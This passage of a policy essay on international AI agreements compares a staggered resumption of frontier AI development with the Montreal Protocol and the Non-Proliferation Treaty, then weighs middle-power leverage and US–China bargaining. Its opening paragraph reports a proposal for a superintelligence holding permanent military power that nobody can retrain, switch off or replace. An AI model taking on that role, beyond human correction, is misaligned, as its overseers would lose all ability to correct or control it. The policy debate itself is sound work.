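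An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes that the US offer other countries a guarantee by designing its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The US could still grow as rich as it liked, but it would be handing military power permanently to an AI. For the guarantee to be binding, the US would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. Other countries would also have to verify that no group of Americans could ever take that power back. The essay acknowledges that this might seem insane to the US. According to the essay, the handover would probably be gradual at best, with no clear moment at which the guarantee takes effect.

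### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set two timetables for ending the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year could take each step ten years later than other countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that they could increase their use before the limits applied. Developed countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, apart from small exemptions, while developing countries had until 2010.

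The delay alone did not persuade the two largest developing countries to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. Members also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in the chemicals with them.

Two features of the fund would suit an AI agreement. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries, so donors don't control it alone. The 1990 amendment also tied obligations to payment. If a developing country couldn't comply because the money or technology had not arrived, it could tell the other parties, and they could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered its case.

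The donors are still paying 35 years later, though less than their advisers recommend. The replenishment agreed in 2023 was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 41% to 57% of the estimate. Unspent money may explain part of the drop, since the Environmental Investigation Agency complained in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the fund was spending too slowly.

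Compliance has been good. Developing countries are ahead of schedule in giving up HCFCs, which replaced many uses of CFCs, although the Environmental Investigation Agency is concerned that reported production has exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. The parties later extended the protocol to HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases. Almost all parties met their first HFC targets, and HFC use in developing countries has been falling since 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). There has also been cheating. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

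The ten-year delay, however, benefited developing countries, because their factories could put off giving up the chemicals. Under a staggered resumption, a waiting state would have to put off gaining a technology that might make its rival more powerful. Industry had also found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and refrigeration posed no military threat to other states. The protocol is good evidence that rich countries will keep paying into a shared fund for decades, but it provides little evidence about whether a great power would accept second place.

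### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is closer to an AI agreement in what it restricts. Five states could keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and every other member promised never to acquire any. In exchange, those members received a right to civilian nuclear technology, help developing it, and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

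| | Montreal Protocol | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| How states differ | Developing countries take each step ten years later | Five states keep nuclear weapons and the rest renounce them |
| What the less favoured or poorer states receive | Money for the costs of compliance | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament |
| Who controls the benefit | A committee with equal numbers from both groups | Mostly the states that supply it |
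| Membership | 198 parties | About 190 |
| Refusals and exits | None that lasted | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew |

The bargain has held better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and in 2026 nine do. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American protection of allies and the cost of building a bomb. But four of the nine are outside the treaty, and most of those four believed they faced a serious military threat. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after it withdrew for the second time.

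The five nuclear states have only partly kept their promise. The world had fewer than 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened, about 70,000 in 1986 and roughly 12,000 in 2025. The large reductions came at the end of the Cold War, when they suited Washington and Moscow. The treaty sets no deadline for reaching zero, and New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired. According to Finke, 95 states have signed a newer treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has.

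The civilian benefits were not exclusive to members either. In 2008, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested weapons. This gave states that had accepted the restrictions to get the technology reason to question what they had gained.

Unlike the non-nuclear members of the NPT, a state waiting under an AI agreement would know when its inferior status would end, which is a large advantage. If that date could be postponed indefinitely, the agreement would begin to resemble the NPT, and the states most worried about their security would be the most likely to refuse it.

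### What smaller states can bargain with

Few smaller states could train a frontier model as soon as the agreement allowed it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes their choice as one between dependency and weakness. A supplier of American or Chinese AI can cut them off, copy their data or raise its prices, but they fall behind if they avoid using it. A staggered resumption would make both problems worse for a while, because the best models would come from one country.

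Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier models together, as European countries did with aircraft at Airbus. These countries would start far behind in computing power. In the data they use for October 2025, the US had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford those sums, though most countries could not do so alone. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the US and China.

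According to the essay in Forethought's newsletter, middle powers would find it very hard to catch up and should instead use what the US needs from them as leverage. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make much of the equipment and many of the parts that go into AI chips. They could make supply conditional on equal access to frontier models, host data centres on their own soil and invest in the leading companies. They would also need a credible alternative to the US, and the essay identifies China as the only one. It describes a threat to sell chip-making equipment to China instead of the US as far outside ordinary politics.

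A halt would hold the frontier still while a joint project bought chips and hired staff. That makes the plan of Abecassis and colleagues more realistic, if the agreement lets its members train up to the existing frontier. But if the US then resumed first, Chinese models would fall further behind during the head start, and middle powers' threat to switch suppliers would weaken just when they needed it. Middle powers would do better to get their access, chips and data centres before they agreed to the order in which states resume.

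Developing countries have less leverage, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many of them care more about getting AI infrastructure, data and compute than about writing their own rules. China is competing for their support. Asia Times reported that in July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A jointly run fund like the Montreal one, with cheap access to models, would probably keep many of these countries in an AI agreement, since few would have to give up a frontier programme to join.

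### Whether any terms suit both Washington and Beijing

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that a shared danger doesn't settle how states should share power. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Those terms could attract Beijing, but Washington would probably reject them for the same reason. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. Better inspections can't fix this, because they show only whether a state is keeping its obligations, not whether it should want to.

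Gan's payoffs help show when the objection holds. Control is worth the same amount to both states, so one state can gain a share only if the other loses it. Only lower danger creates a gain that they can divide. In the earlier example, an ordered resumption halves the risk but leaves an equal rival with a fifth of the control. The rival is 0.36 worse off than in a race, while the first state is 1.56 better off. If the first state paid the rival any amount between 0.36 and 1.56, both would be better off than in a race.

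A payment of 0.36 in advance would be enough for the waiting state. If the payment comes later, doubt about receiving it narrows the range of workable amounts. A waiting state that saw a 50% chance of being paid would want a promise of at least 0.72. If it put the chance below 23%, the first state could not promise enough without giving up its whole gain.

The range disappears if governments think an ordered resumption is no safer than a race. Washington then loses exactly as much as Beijing gains from any concession, and Friedman is right. The range also disappears if the alternative is a continued stable halt. Gan values that halt at 5.0 for the two states together, compared with 3.2 for the ordered resumption, so no payment could make both of them prefer to restart. Even a restart with no risk would be worth only 4.4. But these payoffs leave out new medicines and economic growth, and a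 government that expected a lot of either might still want to resume.

In 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government acted as if a halt would bring much benefit to share. The Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause in September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". China has signed international statements on AI safety, but its public position favours openness over restraint, according to Euronews (2026). Those positions would have to change before a halt could begin. States negotiating the end of a halt would presumably take the danger more seriously, so their current lack of interest is only weak evidence of what they would accept then.

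American politics also makes it harder for the US to make credible promises. Friedman points out that Congress controls spending and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A president could offer China money or chips and leave office before they arrived. The US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after agreeing to it, when a new president objected to its terms. Beijing would have good reason to want the money or chips before the head start.

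Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, outside help in settling disputes, and concessions that either side can reverse, such as conditional relief from export controls. Brookings, a Washington think tank, is even more cautious. It argues that US–China talks should start with technical experts regularly exchanging information, not with a trade of concessions.

Reversible concessions are easier to offer but worth less as guarantees, because the first state can withdraw them once it is ahead. The parties could reduce this problem by dividing a six-month head start into three two-month periods, with the first state delivering chips or money before each one. If it missed the second delivery, the waiting state could resume training at once, having lost two months instead of six.

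The terms would also depend on how evenly matched the two states were. In the earlier calculation without copying, a waiting state with a ninth of its rival's compute loses only about a month by waiting six months, so a modest payment and a firm date might be enough. But the US would gain equally little from making China wait, and it might not think going first was worth paying for. Between equals, the head start is worth much more to the first state, and the waiting state would ask for a larger payment.
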